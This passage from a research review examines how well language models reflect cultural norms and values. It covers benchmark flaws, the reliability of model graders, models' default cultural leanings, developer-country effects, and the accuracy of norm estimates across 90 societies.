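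Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and counted how often a model chose the more secular or freedom-minded one. Models chose that option 57% of the time when they had to act on a user's behalf and 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour. The models' rankings were still more similar across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings than would be expected by chance. The top and bottom of the ranking were the most stable, while one model in the middle moved from 19th to 4th place on one axis when the role changed. However, the order of the options was fixed, and the more secular or freedom-minded option came second in over 90% of the scenarios where the researchers could classify it. A pilot study found no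 large effect of order, but given Kamal and colleagues' results, a preference for the second option could still account for part of a model's score.

### Six problems in how benchmarks treat culture

Even a perfectly steady score can rest on a poor idea of culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, identify six recurring problems in the benchmarks they examined:

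- Sources that overrepresent some people. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday norms, draws on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male.
- Countries treated as cultures. SeaExam, a test for Southeast Asia, attributes norms to "Chinese culture" as if all Chinese people shared them.
- A few annotators treated as representatives of a group. BLEnD relies on five people per question, who can't cover differences of class, generation and religion.
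- Moral judgement reduced to survey scales. MoralBench scores ethical views using a theory developed mainly with Western, educated samples.
- Agreement taken for granted. Social Chemistry 101 records people's differing explanations, but models trained on it learn the most common answers.
- Missing context. BBQ, a test of bias, asks about stereotypes without the social history behind them.

The Indonesian birthday scene has several of these problems, since it doesn't specify the guest's relationship to the host or the host's ethnic group. The critique is qualitative, though. It covers a hand-picked set of benchmarks and doesn't estimate how much any of these problems changes a model's score. The classification is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text criticises BBQ for lacking context, but the table doesn't list that problem for BBQ.

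### Are automated graders reliable?

When models write free-form answers, another model usually grades them, and this grader needs testing as much as the survey questions do. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries. Each read 31 short texts adapted to their country, most of them conversations with an AI, and answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether the AI had shown a particular fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. Four models then judged the same texts.

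The best grader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.633 for agreement with the majority label of each country's annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and matched the majority in 67.7% of cases, so even a good grader differed from the local majority about a third of the time.

The annotators also often disagreed with each other. On the same scale, agreement within a country ranged from 0.103 in France to 0.543 in Nigeria. The majority view of five French annotators who hardly agree is a weak standard, so a grader that departs from it isn't clearly wrong. The models agreed best with the majority in countries where people agreed with each other.

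The models' labels also varied less from country to country than people's did, which is more worrying for cultural alignment. Human annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, classified some scenarios as stereotyping that annotators elsewhere considered only partly so or not at all. A grader that understates these differences would tend to reward answers that suit an average of all countries. This conclusion is limited because the study concerned faults of AI systems, not etiquette, and because each country's annotators read different texts, which may explain some of the variation.

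Model graders are better at applying a written standard than at noticing errors that no standard describes. In *CURE* (2025), a model grader's scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators who used the same scoring guide. Arif and colleagues' graders also mostly agreed with people who had the documented norm in front of them. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 long replies, and no model found more than 48% of those errors. One Indonesian story used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Graders may miss this kind of error because the story states nothing false.

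A grader that works for one group may fail for another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five model graders' ratings of AI-generated stories with ratings by representatives of five African communities. The correlations were between 0.82 and 0.89 for the Luo, but none was statistically significant for the amaXhosa after correction for multiple tests. A grader validated on one community or a mixed pool of annotators therefore needs to be checked again for each new group.

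### What a reference work can show

A written key such as the Cultural Atlas covers dozens of countries in a similar format and gives every model the same target. A high score shows that a model's answers match a published description of a country's customs. But because the key gives no percentages, the score can't show how closely those answers match people's behaviour. For example, the entry on presents would be the same whether 55% or 95% of Indonesian hosts set them aside.

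Errors in the answer key also distort comparisons between good models. If 10% of the entries in a two-option test no longer describe what most people do, a model that perfectly predicted current behaviour would score 90%, while one that had memorised the reference work would score 100%. A difference of a few points between high-scoring models may therefore reflect memorisation of the reference work more than accuracy about the country.

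Local people can correct some of these errors. For *NormViz* (2026), 212 annotators from 16 countries looked at pairs of images illustrating a norm and labelled each one as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. They did not have to follow the intended label. The researchers kept only pairs on which a majority agreed. This removes many mistaken entries, but also customs that people dispute. The labels also record what annotators consider appropriate, which can differ from what they do.

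### The case for simple surveys

Surveys report the percentage of people who give each answer, which reference works do not. Large international surveys ask the same questions of samples meant to represent each country's population, so researchers can compare many models with many countries on one scale. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* acknowledges this advantage, though it criticizes surveys for what they leave out. GYROval's scenarios are closer to everyday life than a questionnaire, but no people have answered them, so the results can rank models without showing which society any of them resembles.

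The advantage depends on keeping the survey's wording. The survey asks how important God is, but AceGPT-7B often refused that question, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median ratio fell to 0.95.

Most of the problems in this section also concern the models' answers, not the human data, and researchers can reduce them by asking each question in several wordings and with the options in different orders, reporting the spread along with the average, and counting refusals separately. Averaging won't remove every bias, though. Both the friendly and the combative tone tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values, so researchers still have to justify the tone they choose.

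The human data also have a weakness, because a survey question may not mean the same thing in every country. Didenko and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over this problem. One analysis found that an index of freedom-minded values, built from the World Values Survey, isn't equivalent across countries, except for its questions about reproductive and sexual choices. Christian Welzel, who created the index, argues that requiring strict equivalence is too demanding. If the critics are right, some of the measured distance between a model and a country comes from how people there understand the questions.

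## Whose culture does a model show when no country is named?

In a September 2024 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus, Tao and colleagues posed the question that later studies of default profiles address. They tested five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), on the ten questions behind the cultural map. When the prompt named no country, all five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

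The nearest country changed from version to version. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4o to Finland. Jordan was the most distant country for all four. All five models tested leaned towards self-expression values but differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean could come from the English prompts, a skew in the training text or the values of the US-based developers. Their data can't separate these causes, because every prompt was in English and every model came from the same company.

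They also tested whether cultural prompting corrects the lean. When the prompt described the respondent as born and living in a particular country, GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to the local ones for 71% of them. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distances from Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by similar amounts. GPT-4o's closeness to Finland without the country prompt is therefore poor evidence that it knows much about Finns. When prompted to answer as a Finn, it may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland, though the distances don't show which way its answers moved.

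### Newer models on survey questions

Newer models from other companies mostly show the same lean. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different questionnaire about values to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that most favoured the United States when the prompt named no culture. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the cultural map method on open-weight models and found that they also leaned Western by default.

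Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) made the widest comparison of this kind in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models what percentage of people would choose each option in 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared these percentages with the survey results in 66 countries and regions. Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance, and 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.817 with China, 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt.

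Some countries are easier to match than others because their people answer much as the rest of the world does. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average human answers against each country. For the United States, that average did about as well as DeepSeek-R1. It did better than the model for most countries, including Chile and especially developing countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 beat the average for only a few countries, including Canada. Its high score with the United States is therefore weaker evidence of an American outlook than it first seems. The results show more clearly that the model underserves most of the world.

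The instructions also asked for the model's understanding of "how humans may respond", not for its own view, so the study measures how a model expects people in general to respond. A model could in principle expect people to respond much as Americans would without giving American advice.

### When models choose the place themselves

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, used a more open test. They wrote 1,320 questions that named no location, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages. They put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2, and told each model to choose a place and be brief. Another model then extracted the countries from each answer, and was 98% accurate on a sample the researchers checked by hand.

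The language of the prompt had the largest effect. The share of answers about countries where that language is official ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. When the prompt was in Indonesian, an average of 76% of answers were about Indonesia. In English, Japan appeared most often, in about 27% of answers, compared with 19% for the United States.

Japan and the United States were also mentioned most often in most other languages, once the researchers excluded countries where the prompt's language is official. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two did the reverse, and Gemini mentioned them equally. The ranking also varied by topic. The United States came first on geography and the economy, while Japan dropped to third or fourth on politics and history.

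Models also sometimes give the correct local answer but add unrequested American norms, which *Location Not Found* (2026) found in 17.5% of responses on average. For example, one reply about an international phone code gave the Korean code, then the American and Japanese ones. Such additions were most common in questions about government, infrastructure and language. They were rare in questions about leisure and culture, where models tended to assume the most populous of the countries that share a language, which is a problem for users in the smaller ones.

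### Does the concentration come from pretraining or post-training?

To find out where the preference for a few countries arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight older open-weight models with their base versions, which have only been pretrained. They used only the English questions for this comparison. The table gives the average number of answers, out of 1,320, that mentioned each country.

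| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 |
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |

The post-trained models named more countries in total, but spread their answers less evenly among them. They also answered more questions, as the last row shows, which accounts for part of any increase. Among usable answers, Japan's share rises from about 14% to 26%, while the United States' share falls slightly, from 28% to 26%. Post-training greatly strengthened the preference for Japan in these models, but the United States was already prominent after pretraining.

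The OLMo models have public intermediate versions, which help show when the change happened. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 after supervised fine-tuning (another name for instruction tuning) and reached 478 by the end of training. In OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 at the same step. Later steps usually changed the counts less.

Post-training may strengthen the preferences a model learned in pretraining, but this can't fully explain the results. The base models mentioned the United States twice as often as Japan, so strengthening their preferences should have favoured the United States. The example replies used in fine-tuning may favour Japan, but the researchers did not examine them. They also had to prompt the base models differently, with worked examples that named two countries. When they gave the same prompt to post-trained OLMo models,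 the lean towards Japan and the United States largely remained.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a similar pattern in survey answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied slightly more than people's, by about the same amount for Western and non-Western populations. After the first post-training stage, its answers varied too little, and the shortfall was larger for non-Western populations. Those answers were conditioned, but both studies suggest that models begin to treat countries more unequally during supervised fine-tuning.

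### Choosing between conflicting advice

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, tested which advice models prefer when several cultures would give different answers. They used 2,182 dilemmas about work, family, education and other areas of life. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, one for each of the ten groups of societies in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. They did not label the answers by culture, and they systematically varied the order. A model with no preference would choose each group's answer 10% of the time.

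All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The averages were 20.2% for Nordic Europe, 12.4% for Germanic Europe, 11.5% for Sub-Saharan Africa and 11.3% for the English-speaking group. The Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) and Eastern Europe (5.6%) came last. Nordic answers also led in all seven areas of life, most clearly on family matters (23.9%).

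"Western" is a loose description of this result, since the African answers did slightly better than the English-speaking ones. The models' stated reasons don't sound especially Nordic either. Loyalty to one's family or group appeared in 38.2% of cases and gender equality in only 5.7%.

The labels also depend on a model's idea of each culture. An OpenAI model wrote all the answers from descriptions of the ten groups, and five reviewers checked that each was reasonable and distinct. No sample of Swedes or Egyptians chose between the answers. If the OpenAI model made its Nordic answers more moderate or better as advice, other models could prefer them for reasons unrelated to culture. All the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show whether someone writing in Arabic would get the same advice.

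### Why the studies name different countries

Different results place models closest to Finland, the United States, Japan or the Nordic countries, but these results don't contradict each other. They differ partly because the studies compared models with different sets of cultures. Luther and Brown's study covered six cultures, none of them Nordic, whereas Tao and colleagues compared models with 107 countries and territories.

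The tasks also differ. A model that sets an answer about festivals in Japan is giving an example, perhaps because Japanese festivals are familiar to readers abroad. That is little evidence of whether it would answer a question on religion or divorce as Japanese people do. The same model could give survey answers close to Finland's, write about Japanese gift wrapping when asked for a custom, and still tell a host whose country is not given to open the present in front of the guest, as many Americans would. On everyday norms, the default may be less distinctive. In Eriksson and colleagues' 90-society study, the models' ratings with no country named were only 0.19 to 0.30 points from their average for all societies, on a scale five points wide.

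It is therefore risky to call a model American or Nordic by default. However, the survey studies agree that countries in the Middle East and North Africa are among the furthest from the default, both on the map and on the global-opinion questions. These countries also do badly in *CCD-Bench*.

### Does a model reflect its developer's country?

For American models, a bias towards the developer's country and a bias towards the English-language web would produce much the same answers. Chinese models are a better test, because for them the two biases would produce different answers.

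The developer-country hypothesis predicts models' values poorly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral foundations to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the skew only slightly.

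The table shows Liu and colleagues' scores for how well six models matched Chinese survey answers, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from China.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompt | Chinese prompt | English, as a Chinese person | Chinese, as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| GPT-4 | US | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.872 |
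| Llama 3 | US | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.863 |

GPT-5 matched China best in every column, and the Chinese models had no general advantage. Prompting in Chinese helped all six models. China's answers differ from those of most other countries, which lowers every model's score.

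Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer as 63 types of people from the three countries. None of the models matched its home country best, and the worst match was between the Chinese model and Chinese people. That model, Qwen3-4B, was by far the smallest of the three, which may partly explain the poor match. In *CCD-Bench*, models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country did not. DeepSeek's choices were closest to those of a group that included Anthropic's and Meta's models, while Qwen's fell in a group with Google's and OpenAI's.

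The evidence for the hypothesis is much stronger on politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and found that models from different regions judged the same figures differently. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made models choose between countries in paired scenarios and compared base models with post-trained ones from seven developers. After post-training, the models from six of the seven shifted towards their developer's country or region. The model from Mistral, a French company, favoured France only when prompted in French.

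Developers may have stronger reasons to adjust what a model says about their government or its rivals than what it says about divorce or trust in strangers. On those social topics, models from different countries may have learned from much of the same text. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. There is also some evidence that a model's home country influences its answers outside politics. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives. But they compared only one model from each country, so differences between the companies could also explain the result.

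A smaller trace of the developer's country appears in where models set their answers. Post-training increased mentions of China in all three Qwen2.5 models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest, and reduced them in all five models from American and French developers. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues stress that post-training makes models more alike whatever their origin, but this change suggests that it can also make them differ by origin. The pattern may not have lasted, since the newer Qwen3-Next mentioned China less often than six of the other seven models in the 24-language test, excluding prompts in Chinese.

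## How accurately can a model estimate the norms and choices of a named society?

Naming a society in the prompt makes clear whose customs are meant, so a model's errors are better evidence of how much information it has about that society. The broadest such test is the 90-society comparison by Eriksson and colleagues. Its human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey behind *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). The 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing, eating and kissing, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a party.

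Eriksson and colleagues asked each of four models for every society's average ratings five times, and averaged the replies.

### Good on manners, poor on differences between societies

| Model | Size of differences between societies (ratio) | Pattern of differences between societies (correlation) | Pattern within a society (correlation) | Overall shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
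| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | −0.44 |

The high within-society correlations mean that the models could mostly tell which behaviours people in a society accept. They were much worse at telling in which societies a given behaviour is more acceptable. Even Gemini's average correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation between societies. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the survey and in the models' replies, but correcting for it raises these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

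Within a society, the models exaggerated the gap between good and bad manners, spreading their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. A general reluctance to use the ends of the scale therefore doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies. The models were also too strict on average, as the negative shifts in the last column show.

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures of differences between societies. This is weak evidence that newer models are no better, because GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning.

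### Why kissing is easier than talking

The average correlations combine very different results for individual behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of the behaviours by correlation was much the same for the other three models.

The kind of objection a behaviour raises may help explain this. Participants also said what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as its main problem, for instance that it was vulgar, was inconsiderate or made no sense. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better GPT-5 identified which societies accept the behaviour, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies differ on it. Before testing the other three models, the researchers preregistered (publicly committed to) the prediction that the same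 pattern would appear, and it did in all three. Concerns about inconsiderate behaviour didn't predict accuracy in the same way.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. A travel guide may well warn visitors about kissing in public, but it is unlikely to mention that reading a newspaper at work is slightly less acceptable in one country than in another.

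In the survey, societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity tend to be more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. A model could therefore estimate a country's attitude to kissing just from how liberal the country is. The same shortcut would fail for behaviour that bothers other people in a particular situation, because liberal societies tend to be stricter about that.

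The 15 behaviours don't include opening a present in front of the guest, which would help to distinguish between these explanations because few people would call it vulgar but guides such as the Cultural Atlas mention it. With so few behaviours, any explanation is provisional.

### Are the estimates better for richer countries?

Models' errors tended to be smaller for more developed societies. After the researchers removed each society's overall shift, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.60 points in the best-estimated society to 1.34 in the worst. Across the four models, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77.

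Much of the models' greater accuracy for rich countries may come from how people use the rating scale rather than from better knowledge of those countries. Average ratings in more developed societies tend to vary more from one scenario to another, and the models' ratings vary widely for every society. Suppose a model rates arguing at a funeral −2 and laughing at a party +2 in every country. It is off by 0.2 points in a country where people's average ratings are −1.8 and +1.8, and by a full point in one where they are −1 and +1, although it has no information specific to either country.

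More developed societies also tend to have norms closer to the average of the other societies, which makes them easier to estimate. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both this closeness and the spread of ratings, most of the link between development and accuracy disappeared. A small link remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, and none was clearly detectable for the other two models. However, development and the spread of ratings are closely related, with a correlation of 0.71, so the adjustment can't conclusively separate their effects.

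A regional comparison also suggests that the models are not simply better at estimating Western societies' norms. When a Western society's rating of a scenario differed from the average of all societies, GPT-5's estimate moved in the same direction by about 0.25 points for each point of difference. The figure was also 0.25 for African societies, but 0.38 for Asian ones. All four models reproduced the distinctive features of Asian societies best. Larger errors still affect users in countries such as Rwanda, whatever the cause.

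### Does the local language help?

People took the survey in their own languages, while the models received English prompts. To test whether this made the models less accurate, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. With English prompts, the models had understated the differences between societies, and using the survey languages removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall.

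However, a prompt in another language can evidently make a model's answers vary more between countries without drawing on better knowledge of those countries. In a further test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered in English, its differences between the countries were 41% as large as the measured ones. When it answered about all four in Turkish, its differences grew to 74% but followed the measured ones less closely.

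Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so a model can identify the society only from the country's name. The correlation between each model's estimated difference between the two countries and the real difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. None of the models captured the difference in either language.

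The survey didn't ask about kissing in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison leaves out the behaviour on which models distinguish societies best. This makes the failure slightly less damning, but it still matters to anyone who hopes an Arabic prompt will produce advice suited to a particular Arab country.

### The model's own picture of the United States

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, and compared each model's default ratings with its estimates for the 90 named societies. For three models, the default ratings were closest to the estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to the estimates for Australia, followed by the United States.

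Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 40th and 81st in how close its estimates were to the average of the other societies' estimates. Similarity to other societies therefore doesn't explain why a model's estimates for the United States are close to its default.

The match was much weaker when the researchers compared the default profile with people's actual ratings. The United States then ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. When no country is named, these models' answers are therefore closer to their estimates of American norms than to the norms Americans report.

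### Missing knowledge, poor prompts or poor calibration?

Eriksson and colleagues leave open why models understate the differences between societies. The models may have learned little about individual societies, or they may have learned more than the prompts bring out. They may also have learned which societies are stricter but convert that information into numbers badly, a calibration problem.

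The study gives some reasons to doubt that calibration explains all of the error. If the models had the right pattern and only made every difference too small, the correlations across societies would be perfect. The measured correlations are far lower, so a good part of the error must come from missing knowledge or a failure to bring it out.

Simple changes to the prompt helped little. The researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, without mentioning survey participants, and in another version used a scale from 0 to 100. The models still underestimated the differences in every case. Other prompts could still work better, particularly ones that give a model examples or relevant documents.

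Another possible cause is that the people surveyed differed from the people named in the prompt. The survey relied on convenience samples, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its correlation with students' ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt mentioned people in general. Participants' answers to the survey's questions about values also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. Representative data on everyday norms would still be a stronger standard.

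Models did little better at estimating how norms change. For 26 societies, the researchers could compare the new ratings with a survey from about twenty years earlier. They asked the models to estimate the ratings for both periods and checked whether the estimated change went in the right direction. Gemini was right for 62% of scenarios and the other three models for 45% to 50%, excluding listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known. Most of these models would therefore be a poor guide to whether a documented norm, such as the one about Indonesian presents, is outdated.

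### How can a model beat most Americans at estimating American norms?

Results from a single country look much more favourable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios by 555 people in the United States. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The researchers asked models to predict each scenario's average rating on a scale from 0 to 9, then compared how close the models and the individual participants came to that average.

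GPT-4.5's predictions were more accurate than those of all 555 participants, with an average error of 0.68 points. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also tested the models with their predictions rounded. After rounding, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better than 96% to 99.6% of participants.

However, the models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A participant who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would therefore count as inaccurate, even if they know that most Americans disapprove. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people who rate appropriateness largely report what they think the shared norm is.

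A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the average ratings of the same scenarios. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even though the task was to estimate an average.

The study also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' estimates helped little. Averaging many people's estimates improved them greatly, and combining people with models worked best. One shared mistake appeared in the earlier study, where three of the four models rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because they treated it as a private activity that disrupts the service, while Americans thought of hymns and scripture.

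The American results are compatible with the poor results across societies because the two kinds of test measure different things. Within one country, ratings vary mostly between behaviours, and people almost everywhere consider fighting at a job interview worse than drinking water in a park. A model that knows general manners can therefore do well on such a test without knowing what is distinctive about the country. The 90-society study supports this reading, since the models' estimates varied too little between societies but still had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the ratings within a society.

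In other countries, models do not beat nearly everyone at estimating local norms. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with individual participants in each of the 90 societies, using people's own ratings as in the first American study. Averaged over societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the society's average than 82% of participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58%, GPT-5 than 55% and GPT-5.4 than 46%. GPT-5's figure ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. The models' excessive strictness explains some of their shortfall, because it lowers their scores even when they rank the scenarios correctly.

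### From approval to choices

All the results so far concern how acceptable people find an act, and people don't always choose what they approve of. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of responses. It combines 20 existing data sets whose participants come from more than 130 countries. For some questions, participants choose between actions, as in moral dilemmas and economic gambles. For others, they describe themselves, judge a joke or answer a question of fact.

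The model predicts what share of a group chose each option. The score compares its error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance between prediction and people ÷ distance between equal shares and people)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose 80% of a group choose the first of two options. An equal split is off by 0.30. A model that predicts 62% is off by 0.18, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.18/0.30), or 40. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole data set, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly split.)

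The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below 0, meaning their predictions were less accurate than an equal split across the answer options. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning before answering didn't help. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided, so a tuned model may be particularly poor at representing a custom that a society disputes.

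These scores are a weak guide to how well models represent particular countries. In half of the benchmark, models predict the combined answers of everyone in a data set, and in the other half, the answers of people who share an attribute, such as age. A model could score 40 overall while predicting Canadians well and Kenyans badly. All the prompts were in English, including those based on surveys that people had answered in other languages. The models had the most difficulty with groups defined by religion or ideology, which suggests they may represent communities within a country poorly.

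### Simulating 70,000 people in 74 countries

The Global Preference Survey allows a more direct comparison of countries. It measures six economic preferences: willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfair treatment. Many of its questions describe concrete choices, such as one between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger one. Another question resembles the birthday present example. A stranger goes out of their way to guide a lost traveller and refuses any money, and the traveller, who is carrying six presents of different prices, decides whether to give one as thanks.

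*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* had eight models take this survey in place of about 70,000 of its real participants. Each prompt described one participant by age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability. It was generally in the original survey's language, with amounts in the local currency, and it told the model to begin its answer with "I will".

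Within a country, the models had some success in predicting which people were more willing to take risks and which were more patient. The link between predicted and actual preferences was positive in over 97% of cases for these two preferences, but in only about half for trust, which is no better than chance.

Most of this success came from demographic information. Controlling for gender, age and cognitive ability shrank the link between predicted and actual preferences by about 78%, while controlling for country made no significant difference. The models had apparently learned patterns such as how risk-taking varies with age, but captured little that was specific to a person's country.

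The researchers also divided the countries into two groups by cultural measures, such as how individualistic or traditional they are, and checked whether the models' preferences differed between the groups in the same direction as people's. The direction matched in 57.9% of cases, compared with 78.5% when the groups were based on gender, age or cognitive ability. Random noise is unlikely to explain the poor result, because the models' country averages hardly changed when the researchers calculated them from different halves of the sample.

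Predictions were more accurate for countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure. Population and the number of internet users made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a model represents a country well simply because many people there write online.

### Gambling in four cities

Economic games are a stricter test, because researchers can compare a model's choice with the choice a person made in the same game. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery games from surveys in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. In one of the Dhaka games, participants chose between two lotteries:

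- a 40% chance of 8 and a 60% chance of 6, worth 6.8 on average
- a 40% chance of 20 and a 60% chance of 1, worth 8.6 on average

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the second lottery, while a cautious person may give up 1.8 on average to avoid the risk of getting only 1. Researchers vary the chances over nine or ten such games to estimate how much people will give up for safety.

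GPT-4o and o1-mini received each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and predicted the person's choices. Their predictions were more cautious than the participants' actual choices, though o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones. Eriksson and colleagues, by contrast, found that local languages modestly improved accuracy, so the effect of language may depend on the model and the task.

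The study can't show much about culture, however. The Dhaka participants were all men, mostly taxi drivers, and half of the Sydney participants had a university degree. The payoffs also differed between cities, and some games offered a sure payment while others didn't. A difference between Dhaka and Sydney could therefore come from occupation, education or the design of the games. Lotteries also involve only one person, so they can't test whether a model predicts how people in different societies share money, repay trust or punish unfairness.

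### How much of this evidence concerns behaviour?

Very little of this evidence shows what people actually do in everyday situations. The lottery games recorded choices by 1,307 people in four cities, and SimBench includes some similar gambles, but in both cases people were answering researchers' questions. The Global Preference Survey is stronger than an ordinary questionnaire because experiments have validated its measures, but its participants still reported what they would do with an imaginary present or sum of money.

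The Global Study of Everyday Norms also collected ratings of how common each behaviour is, which are closer to what people do than ratings of appropriateness. But it collected an average of only 377 of these ratings per scenario worldwide, or about four per society, compared with roughly 60 per society for appropriateness. Four ratings are too few to test a model's estimates of what is usual in a particular society, such as Algeria or Saudi Arabia.

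## How much does a language's share of the training data matter?

A common explanation for models' uneven accuracy is that they learn from far more text in some languages than in others. The reasoning is that a language with a larger share of the training text has more pages in which its speakers describe their lives, so a model learns more about what they do and approve of. Its answers should then match theirs better. On this view, a model that is wrong about an Indonesian birthday party has had too little Indonesian text, and developers can fix this by adding more.

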